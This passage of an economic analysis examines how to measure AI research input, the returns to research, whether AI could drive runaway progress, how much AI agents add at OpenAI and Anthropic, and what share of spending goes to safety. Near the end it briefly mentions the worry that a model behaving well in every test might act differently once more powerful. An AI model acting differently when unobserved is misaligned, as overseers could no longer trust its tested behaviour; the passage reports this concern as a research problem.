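All the figures in the table are amounts of money, but the equation needs an amount of research. If researchers' pay doubles and nothing else changes, spending rises without any extra research.

The best-known attempt to deal with this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. According to Erdil and colleagues, the paper measures research input for the whole US economy as national spending on intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which it uses as an estimate of researchers' wages. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired.

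By that measure, research input grew 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew only 1.41% a year. The shortcut gives returns of 0.27, and Bloom and his co-authors' method gives 0.32. If the input were not divided by wages, it would have grown faster and the returns would have looked even lower.

For AI, wages are only part of the problem, because so much of the money goes on computing, and its price has mostly been moving the other way. Two hypothetical adjustments show the effect:

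- If AI researchers' pay rose 10% a year, and pay was the only cost, the input behind the survey's 46% growth would have risen by only 33% a year. The returns would go up from 2.9 to 3.9.
- If the price of a unit of computing fell 30% a year, Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending would buy 5.7 times as much computing each year. The returns would go down from 0.8 to 0.6.

Adjusting for prices can move the two results further apart. A price index for AI research should weight pay and computing by their shares of the cost. Computing made up at least 55% of OpenAI's research expense in 2025, so an index based on wages alone would be badly wrong there. Official statistics adjust for general inflation, which tracks neither cost well.

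Dividing by wages has its own problems, partly because a college graduate in 1949 is not much like one in 2015. Erdil and colleagues also cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that the extra researchers a field attracts may be less productive than the ones it already has, so hiring twice as many people may not double the research input. In AI, dividing by wages can also hide a real increase in research input, such as when a developer pays twice as much to get a better researcher.

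### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil and colleagues compare the shortcut with methods that fit the whole equation to data and allow for random variation. For each of four fields, they had only one long-run figure for progress, so they started with deliberately vague assumptions about the exponents and updated them using that figure. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Field | Research input | Shortcut | Fuller estimate |
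|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests run per day | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | Number of authors | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Number of authors | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Solvers for logic problems | Number of authors | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | Number of authors | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

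Chess has the best data. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other, and they publish the number of tests and the resulting improvements in playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted playing strength into the speed-up that would have produced the same gain. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, so the shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4. Fitting the equation to 255 data points gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

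The shortcut's estimate was therefore too high by a factor of almost three in the field with the best data. Correcting for an error of the same size would lower the survey's 2.9 to about 1.0, right at the cut-off.

In the data for the whole economy, research input and productivity rose so closely together that 66 years of data are only about as useful as three independent observations for estimating *l* and *b* separately. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out that research input had no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who thinks growing research drove US productivity needs a reason beyond these data.

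The computer vision figure is the closest to modern AI, but it is probably too high because its input is a count of authors, which leaves out the growth in computing for experiments. Erdil and colleagues mention this omission as a way to get the input wrong. Including computing would make the input grow faster and lower the estimated returns, quite possibly to below 1.

The cut-off is 1 only if the number of chips stays fixed. In practice, AI also earns money, which can buy more chips. Erdil and colleagues give an example of an economy in which research input comes from capital, and capital grows with output. Growth in that economy runs away if the returns to research and capital's exponent in production add up to more than 1. With an exponent of 0.3, returns of just over 0.7 would be enough, so even the 0.8 from Anthropic's bill would exceed the cut-off.

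### Whether computing can replace researchers

The equation has a single research input, but AI research needs both people and computing. If AI takes over the thinking while the number of chips stays the same, progress may depend on whether good thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well computing and researchers substitute for each other. They use the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies shift between the two when their relative price changes. If researchers' pay rises 10% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 10% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 1. An elasticity above 1 means the two are good substitutes, while one below 1 means each is of limited use without more of the other.

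The condition for runaway progress depends on this elasticity:

- If it is above 1, the returns to research have to be above 1, as before.
- If it is exactly 1, the returns multiplied by labour's share of research costs have to be above 1. With OpenAI's 2025 costs, where labour's share was at most 45%, the returns would need to exceed 2.2.
- If it is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

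The study uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares computing per employee with the price of labour relative to computing.

The two models give contradictory results. In the first, progress depends on the total amount of computing for research, and the elasticity of substitution between people and computing is 2.58, which makes them very good substitutes. In the second, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

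The two models differ mainly in their measure of computing prices. A single calculation has become far cheaper, but frontier models have grown so much that an experiment near their size has become more expensive, even relative to researchers' pay. Changing the method of calculating computing prices also reduces the first model's estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the cut-off of 1. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but that description seems too favorable for this one.

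The second model seems closer to how frontier research works, because a method that helps a small AI model may not help a large one. There is also some statistical evidence for it, since adding the size of training runs to the first model changes the estimate, which should not happen if only total computing mattered. But developers can often predict the results of large runs from small ones, and if AI gets better at this, the shortage of large experiments will matter less.

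The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI that year suggest that final training runs used less than a tenth of all research compute. The definitions differ, but a fixed ratio also implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu admit that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio did change.

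Newer theoretical work includes more inputs but doesn't resolve the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiments, training and the computing needed to run AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour. Better technology in this model lets each chip do more research and reduces the set of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training.

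A forecaster needs separate figures for spending on people and on computing. The US survey can't supply them because it doesn't break down the costs of AI research. Developers' accounts are much more useful, even though they cover only a few companies.

### How long spending can keep growing

AI's share of research spending affects how soon its growth will run into limits. If AI receives 3% of the world's research spending and its budget grows 46% a year, it will account for all of that spending in about nine years, assuming the total stays the same. If it starts at 10% and doubles every year, it will reach that point in just over three years. Starting from about 7%, the estimate for 2026, it would get there in seven years at 46% annual growth.

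Spending on research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the fastest-growing budgets, should be about 1.2% of world research spending in 2026. If it kept growing about 3.5-fold a year, it would equal all of the world's 2026 research spending in less than four years.

World research spending isn't a hard limit on AI spending, because AI developers don't take their money from cancer research, and a boom in AI research raises the total. If the total grew 5% a year, AI spending would take about ten and a half years to reach it instead of nine. Research is only about 2% of the world's output, so in principle AI could grow far beyond today's research budgets. But growth of 46% a year can't last for decades, and fourfold annual growth can't last for even one decade.

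When spending slows, the returns to research determine how much progress slows with it. If people still do the research and the input eventually grows only 5% a year, growth in software efficiency would settle at about 15% a year with returns of 2.9, or about 4% with returns of 0.8. Both rates are far below tripling, so extending today's progress into the 2030s means assuming either that spending keeps growing rapidly or that AI takes over much of the research.

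The main forecasting models handle the limit in different ways:

- Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) has spending on AI rise as a share of world output. It rises faster after a "wake-up", when AI's economic value becomes obvious, and stops at a ceiling. The user chooses the starting shares, growth rates and ceilings, so a wrong starting share carries straight through to the forecast.
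- GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates how much it would be worth investing. It looks for the path of investment that makes people best off over time, and includes a cost for expanding too quickly. Because the gains from automation are so large in the model, it recommends far more investment than companies actually make. That makes it a better guide to what would pay off than to what investors will do.
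- The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, feeds projected paths for computing and staff into its forecasting model. Growth in computing slows in later years as money and chip production become harder to expand.

The sooner a forecaster expects AI to take over research, the less these limits matter. A ceiling that developers reach in 2031 has no effect on a forecast that AI will do most of the research by 2028. But if AI is still just short of that when developers reach the ceiling, the ceiling matters a great deal, because spending would slow before AI could make up for it.

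### Counting research that AI does

AI already does some of this research, and it is unclear how to count its work. The first part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The second part, published in November, reports that the median had reached $2,400 by October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day.

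At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. American businesses spent an average of about $340,000 per research employee in 2023, including equipment and overheads. The median understates OpenAI's total use, because a few people use far more than the rest. The August figures imply an average of at least $940 a day, more than one and a half times the median.

These amounts are at list prices, meaning what a customer would pay for the same use, not what it costs OpenAI. It is an easy mistake to make. Fortune (2026), for instance, describes the $600 as "computing costs". Two ratios from company accounts give a rough idea of the true cost:

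| Basis | Cost per dollar of sales | Cost of $2,400 of AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cost of revenue, 2025 | 57 cents | about $1,370 |
| Anthropic's cost of serving customers, first half of 2026 | at most 18 cents | at most $430 |

OpenAI's ratio is probably too high for this purpose, because its cost of revenue includes the cost of serving free ChatGPT users and may include a share of revenue paid to Microsoft. Anthropic's ratio may not apply to OpenAI at all.

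There is still a case for using the list price when chips are scarce. A developer that uses them for its own research gives up the chance to sell that computing to customers, so the list price is closer to what the research costs the company. But official statistics measure research spending by what an organisation pays, so the lower figure is correct for them. That amount should already be included in the developer's research compute, and adding $2,400 per researcher would count the same chips twice.

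If a start-up buys $2,400 of AI from OpenAI for its research, its research spending rises by $2,400, but OpenAI's might rise by less than a third of that when its own researchers use the same AI for the same work. As AI does more of the work, research spending will depend more and more on whether the company doing the research owns the model.

Neither figure measures the research input that a forecast needs. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. If the trend found by Gundlach and colleagues continues, $2,400 will buy 5 to 10 times as much AI work at today's level a year from now. Research could therefore increase hugely while spending stays flat, and rising wages can make research seem to grow when it hasn't.

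Counting the work directly avoids the price problem, but it requires deciding how much human work an agent's day is worth. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' time for every working day of human labour. Counting an agent's day as equal to a person's would mean that its research labour had roughly quadrupled. But in the six months before the September post, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The amount of use is even less informative. OpenAI reported separately that the median member of its research staff generated 56 times as much agent output in June 2026 as in November 2025, which is not a plausible estimate of how much their research grew.

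Estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI come closer to measuring input. Epoch AI asked language models to make such estimates for code from 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 8% of the days when someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, that person's code was estimated to require more than 24 hours of work without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

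Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work. Discussing similar figures from Anthropic, Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, considers the case where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. In that case, if coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instant can at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Another approach is to look at the results. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They conclude that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

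METR's central estimate is that a benchmark index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

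A doubling is less than a simple count of agents' working days would suggest. If research labour grew fourfold at Anthropic, as it did at OpenAI, and *l* was 1, progress should have become about four times as fast. An agent's day may be worth much less than a person's, or adding more research at once may bring sharply diminishing returns. An *l* of 0.5 would turn a fourfold increase in input into a doubling of the growth rate. Shortages of computing for experiments could also have limited the speedup to a doubling.

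METR's estimate can't show which of these is right, because it measures the results of research rather than the input. The index reflects larger training runs as well as better software, so it isn't the *A* in the equation. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

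## What the choice of measure does to the share spent on AI safety

Safety's share of the effort that goes into AI ranges from 0.02% to 8%, depending on the measure. AI safety research is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. The safety ratio is spending on that work divided by some measure of AI research spending. Measuring the numerator raises several problems beyond those that earlier sections described for the denominator.

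### The claims in circulation

The best-known claim is that safety makes up 2% of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported this figure in April 2024, based on an analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University. ETO divided the number of papers on AI safety by the number of papers on AI, so the 2% isn't a share of spending. A paper that took a student a month counts as much as one whose experiments cost $10 million.

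The most ambitious target is one-third, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for in *Science* in 2024. In the article's 2023 preprint, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their numerator is broad, including both methods for testing whether a model would use dangerous abilities and defences against influence operations, biological risks and cyberattacks that involve AI.

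Their denominator is a company's AI research budget, which the largest technology companies don't publish. Estimates for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together in 2023 run from $22 billion to $111 billion, so a third could be anywhere from $7 billion to $37 billion. The preprint describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning work to make models more capable. If the whole budget went to safety and capabilities, a third for safety would be half the amount for capabilities. Either the researchers expect part of the budget to go to neither, or they use "comparable" loosely.

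*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. The pledge is easy to misread as a fifth of OpenAI's research, but its base stays at the 2023 level while OpenAI's computing grows. If capacity tripled every year, in line with Josh You's estimate for OpenAI's computing spending, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.25% after four.

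Gan's own figure of 5% could also be cited as a statistic, although it is only an assumption in an economic model. The developer in the model puts 50% of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety therefore gets 5% of all computing but 9% of the computing used for research.

### What counts as safety research

A lot of work makes a model both safer and more useful, so people who agree on what a developer does can still disagree about how much of it is safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting computing as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. It puts research with minimal effects on capabilities in a separate category, along with "safeguard classifiers", the programs that check for misuse.

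The last column of the table applies their definitions to five disputed cases.

| Work | Reason to count it as safety | Reason not to | Under Dean and Larsen's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Nobody can control a model that ignores instructions | Customers pay for models that follow them | Capabilities |
| Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model | It could expose hidden aims | It can show developers how to build better models | Non-capabilities, if the benefit to capabilities is minimal |
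| Security, such as preventing the theft of a model | A thief could remove the safeguards | Every company protects its property | No category of its own |
| Filters that block misuse | They stop people getting help with weapons | Running them is part of the service | Safeguard classifiers |
| Testing before release | It can reveal dangerous abilities | The same tests show developers what to improve | Depends on whether the work improves later models |

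Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a crisp definition, and their wording varies. In one place they count work with "any" benefit to capabilities as capability research, but in another they exclude work with a "minimal" benefit. This matters less for checking whether a company has really slowed its capability research, since they mainly need to stop the company from hiding such research under another name. But a safety ratio based on their definition would be too low, because the definition counts all work that serves both safety and capabilities as capability research.

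The five cases cover most of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis of papers at three leading machine learning conferences, sorts 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 into 17 subjects. Five of these roughly match the cases in the table:

- Interpretability has 657 papers.
- Alignment training, which includes teaching models to behave as intended, has 457.
- Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, has 298.
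- Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, has 286.
- Safeguards have 199.

The five subjects together account for 81% of the safety papers. Safety makes up 4.2% of all papers at these conferences if the five subjects count as safety, and 0.8% if they don't. Hardly anyone would exclude all five, but people could disagree in good faith about which to include, and their estimates could differ by a factor of two or three.

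Some safety work isn't research under the *Frascati Manual*. Inventing a new misuse filter can pass the five tests, but running it on customers' requests is production. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems covered more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for closer checks, and the 50 or so most urgent go to people. This work costs money and presumably makes Anthropic's systems safer, but very little of the spending belongs in a research ratio.

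### Who pays for safety research, and how much

AI safety funding comes mainly from foundations, government institutes, public research grants and AI companies. There is no official total for all four. Adding up their budgets would count some money twice, such as a foundation's grant to a university, unless the count followed the OECD's rule of including only spending by those who do the research.

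Foundations' spending is the easiest to check because many publish their grants individually. A few foundations matter much more than the rest. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 120 of the safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, an American funder, while the next most frequent, the Long-Term Future Fund, has 10. But foundations also pay for courses, conferences and policy work, so their AI safety grants total more than their spending on research.

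Government institutes have public budgets, with a similar problem. Britain's AI Security Institute does research, but it also tests companies' models and advises ministers.

The amount of public research grant money that goes to AI safety can only be guessed. The US government counts safety as part of AI and doesn't report it separately. Federal agencies spent $3.9 billion on AI research in 2024. If safety's share of that was between 2% and 8%, as it is in various counts of papers, it received about $80–310 million.

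Company teams probably account for the largest part of AI safety spending, and they are the most secretive about it. Anthropic seems to be the only large developer that has published the share it spends on safety, which EconoTimes reported as 6% of research compute for one week in July 2026. Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on research compute in the first half of the year, and 6% of that would be about $360 million. Its research compute should cost about $19 billion for all of 2026, because spending rose sharply in the second half, and 6% of that is $1.1 billion. Both amounts assume that the week was typical.

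Staff numbers cover the widest range of organisations. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists safety organisations and company teams with their sizes, and gives a total of 620 full-time-equivalent technical staff in 2025. At the American business average of about $340,000 per research employee, 620 people would cost about $210 million a year.

| Part of the numerator | Best figure | How solid it is |
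|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, 2025 | $210 million | A public headcount multiplied by an average cost for all American business research |
| Anthropic's computing for safety, first half of 2026 | $360 million | A disclosed share for one week multiplied by reported spending |
| US federal grants, 2024 | $80–320 million | A guess from counts of papers |
| Government institutes | No separate research total | Disclosed budgets that mix research with other work |
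| Foundations | No official total | Grants disclosed one by one, partly for work already in the staff row |

Adding up the rows wouldn't give a world total, because they cover different years and overlap. They also leave out computing at every developer except Anthropic.

### One total, seven ratios

The staff figure of $210 million is the best for comparing denominators because it isn't limited to one company or country. The table below uses totals from earlier sections and three new ones. The OECD puts venture capital for AI companies worldwide at $258.7 billion in 2025, and Stanford HAI puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion.

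| Denominator | Amount | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | $14.7 billion | 1.4% |
| AI research by businesses in the United States, 2023 survey | $64.8 billion | 0.3% |
| All AI research worldwide, 2025 estimate | $240 billion | 0.09% |
| Venture capital for AI companies worldwide, 2025 | $258.7 billion | 0.08% |
| Private investment in American AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | 0.07% |
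| Corporate investment in AI worldwide, 2025 | $581.7 billion | 0.04% |
| AI capital spending | nearly $1 trillion | 0.02% |

The highest ratio is about 70 times the lowest, although the numerator in each is the same 620 people. Somebody can therefore make safety look neglected by dividing by capital spending, or healthy by dividing by the computing of two companies.

The last four rows don't measure safety's share of research, because most of the money in their totals isn't spent on research. The totals also differ. The OECD puts venture capital for American AI companies at about $194 billion in 2025, two-thirds of Stanford HAI's figure for private investment. Private investment is a wider category, but a reader can't tell that when either figure is described as "AI investment".

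The third row is the best match because its numerator and denominator both cover research worldwide. But the staff figure includes almost no computing, and correcting that matters more than the choice between most of these denominators.

### Leaving computing out of the numerator

Grants and salaries are easier to find than computing bills, so it is tempting to compare safety salaries with everything a developer spends on research. This always makes the ratio too low. For a single developer, the correct ratio is:

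safety ratio = *c* × *s*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *s*₂

Here *c* is computing's share of research spending, *s*₁ is safety's share of computing spending, and *s*₂ is safety's share of the remaining spending, which is mostly on staff. Leaving safety's computing out of the numerator removes the first term but doesn't change the denominator.

Suppose computing makes up 55% of a company's research spending, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. If safety gets 6% of the computing and 10% of the rest, its correct share of research spending is 7.8%. Leaving computing out of the safety figure but not the total gives 4.5%. If computing later grows to 80% of research spending and safety still gets 6% of the computing and 10% of the rest, the correct share falls slightly, to 6.8%, while the mismatched one drops to 2%. The drop in the mismatched figure would look like a collapse in safety research, even though the company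 had barely changed its priorities.

This correction matters in practice. By the estimates above, Anthropic's computing for safety in the first half of 2026, at 6% of its research compute, cost more than the whole field's technical staff did in 2025. That would still be true if the average safety researcher cost $500,000 instead of $340,000.

If OpenAI also put 6% of its research compute into safety, the two companies would spend about $3 billion on safety in 2026. That is about 1% of the world's spending on AI research, more than ten times the 0.09% found by counting only staff. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its share is anywhere near 6%. Still, it suggests that estimates of 0.1% or less are that low mostly because they leave out computing.

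Including computing on both sides would avoid the mismatch, but only the companies have the figures needed. Leaving it out on both sides and comparing the number of safety staff with the number of research staff would also work, but would give little indication of how companies divide their money.

### Counting papers and people

ETO's count of papers, *Still a drop in the bucket*, has the broadest coverage. ETO trained a machine learning model to recognise safety articles in a collection of hundreds of millions of academic papers, using a deliberately wide definition that includes security and "related concerns". It found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI articles. The model sometimes labels an unrelated article as safety, and the count includes only articles with English titles and abstracts, so it misses work published only in Chinese.

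Safety articles roughly quadrupled over that period, but AI research was also growing fast, so safety remained a small part of it. Similar data can give a different share. Semafor reported that 5% of AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, which is more than twice the worldwide share.

The latest data, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019–2024 but don't include safety's share of AI research. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the world total, which implies a world total of about 56,000. ETO's earlier figures imply about 13,500 safety articles with American authors in 2018–2023. In a growing field, that number should have risen when the period moved forward by a year, but it fell. ETO has probably changed its data or its model, so the two editions don't show a trend.

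*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition and newer data. A language model classified all 55,794 papers that three conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019, using their titles and abstracts. It put work on truthfulness, reliability, ethics and fairness in categories separate from safety, although Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues would count at least the ethical work as safety. Safety's share of the papers was 0.3% in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS.

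The two counts are reasonably consistent. Conference papers give safety a share of about 0.9% from 2019 to 2023, and ETO's wider definition should give a higher figure. By the conference count, safety's share of papers in 2026 is more than five times what it was in 2023, so the 2% is out of date. It is also a share of papers rather than of spending.

Some of that rise may be relabelling, as with AI research in the US business survey. A researcher who tests whether a model resists hostile inputs could call the work reliability one year and safety the next. The conferences are also an unusual part of AI research, and counting only their papers leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

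Neither count is much use for estimating what companies spend. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data, where the tenth, the Chinese search company Baidu, has 76. In the conference data, OpenAI has authors on 74 safety papers and Anthropic on 51 over the whole period. Anthropic's safety programme looks small by paper count, but its computing for safety alone probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the first half of 2026.

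Headcounts have the opposite gap, because the 620 staff counted all work at organisations and teams identified as doing safety research. Of the 2026 safety papers whose full text was available, only 150 out of 954 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. The method misses some links, but most safety papers evidently come from researchers such a headcount would leave out, many of them presumably academics who work on safety part-time.

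The headcount of 620 technical staff is also less exact than it looks, because many of its entries are probably estimates. Those for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, for example, both give exactly ten staff. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* nevertheless calls 620 the "true value" when it reports that a 2022 model's forecast of 484 for 2025 was 22% too low. Dividing 620 by the 190,000 people whom American AI research spending could have employed in 2023 gives 0.3%, but this repeats the spending ratio, since the 190,000 comes from dividing the same spending by the same average cost.

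### What a small ratio shows

People who think safety gets too little don't need a precise ratio to make their case. Doubling the share of research compute that Anthropic reported devoting to safety gives only 12%. The highest count of papers gives 8.3%. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company disclosure, 64% of computing goes to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to misuse classifiers. Counting both of the smaller categories as safety research makes safety 11% of the total for the three. None of these figures is much more than a third of what Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues asked for. Anthropic presents itself as a company focused on safety, so it would be surprising if its competitors did much better.

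Anthropic would have to reclassify more than a quarter of its research compute as safety to bring the safety share to a third by relabelling alone. Training models to follow instructions might account for some of that, but hardly all of it.

The best argument against judging safety spending by its share is that a ratio doesn't show how much safety research the world needs or how well the money is used. Anthropic says that safety research usually takes less computing than training a frontier model. If a useful interpretability experiment needs a hundred chips and a training run needs a hundred thousand, a company could fund every good safety idea its staff have and still report that safety gets a tiny share of its spending.

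The ratio can also rise without any extra safety work. In the blog version of Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing to 19% and raises other research from 4% to 11%. That would make other research 37% of research compute, which meets the one-third target. But if the company made the same cut to capability research, used all the freed chips to serve customers and left other research at 4%, the ratio would still almost triple, from 6% to 17%. The slowdown in capability research might well make the world safer even so.

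Timing also matters in Gan's model, because safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, so a dollar spent early protects against more than a dollar spent late. Two developers with the same average ratio can end up with different levels of risk. Moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the starting risk is high, and from 25% to 14% if it is lower. Those percentages follow from assumptions about risk, so they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is. In the model, extra computing for safety helps relatively little if much of the progress would happen without it.

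Gan's model assumes that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of computing, not with the amount, and under that assumption the ratio is exactly the right thing to watch. If computing doubles every six months and safety's share stays at 5%, the safety team has twice as many chips after six months but learns no faster. That makes sense if each generation of models brings new problems as fast as budgets grow. It makes much less sense if the main problems stay the same, since extra chips would then help whatever the capability teams were doing. The real situation is probably somewhere between these two cases.

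Narrow ratios leave out a lot of safety work that companies pay for as product development. A model that refuses to help build weapons, does what users ask and doesn't invent facts is also easier to sell. But companies have the strongest commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice. They have less reason to study whether a model that behaves well in every test might behave differently once it has more power, the failure that many safety researchers worry about most. Counting product work as safety would raise the ratio whether or not anyone was working on that problem.

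Safety gets a small minority of AI research under every definition in use. The claim that it should get a third is harder to support, because that figure seems to be a judgement, not the result of a calculation. The ratio is most informative when tracked for one company over time, as long as the company doesn't change its definitions.

### What a company would have to disclose

Developers already have, or could collect, most of the missing figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, with an estimate of its error and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, picked at random with larger projects more likely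 to be chosen. Readers could then judge whether the company's definition of safety research was reasonable.

These proposals cover only computing. A fair ratio of money would also require:

- Research spending in dollars, with computing and staff as separate lines, for both safety research and all AI research.
- A separate amount for work that serves both safety and capabilities, so that readers can include it or leave it out.
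- The cost of running filters and monitoring, apart from the cost of developing them.
- Grants to outside researchers, so that nobody counts them again at the university that does the work.
- At least a year of data under the same definitions, not a single week.

Companies have a reason to exaggerate the share they spend on safety. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and moving as soon as possible to financial accounts or another channel with real penalties for false reports. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor figures like its 6%.

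Auditing may still be too imprecise for a number this small. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error would be larger than the 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example. A company that passed off that 6% as safety research when it was really capability research could report a safety ratio of 15% instead of the true 6%.
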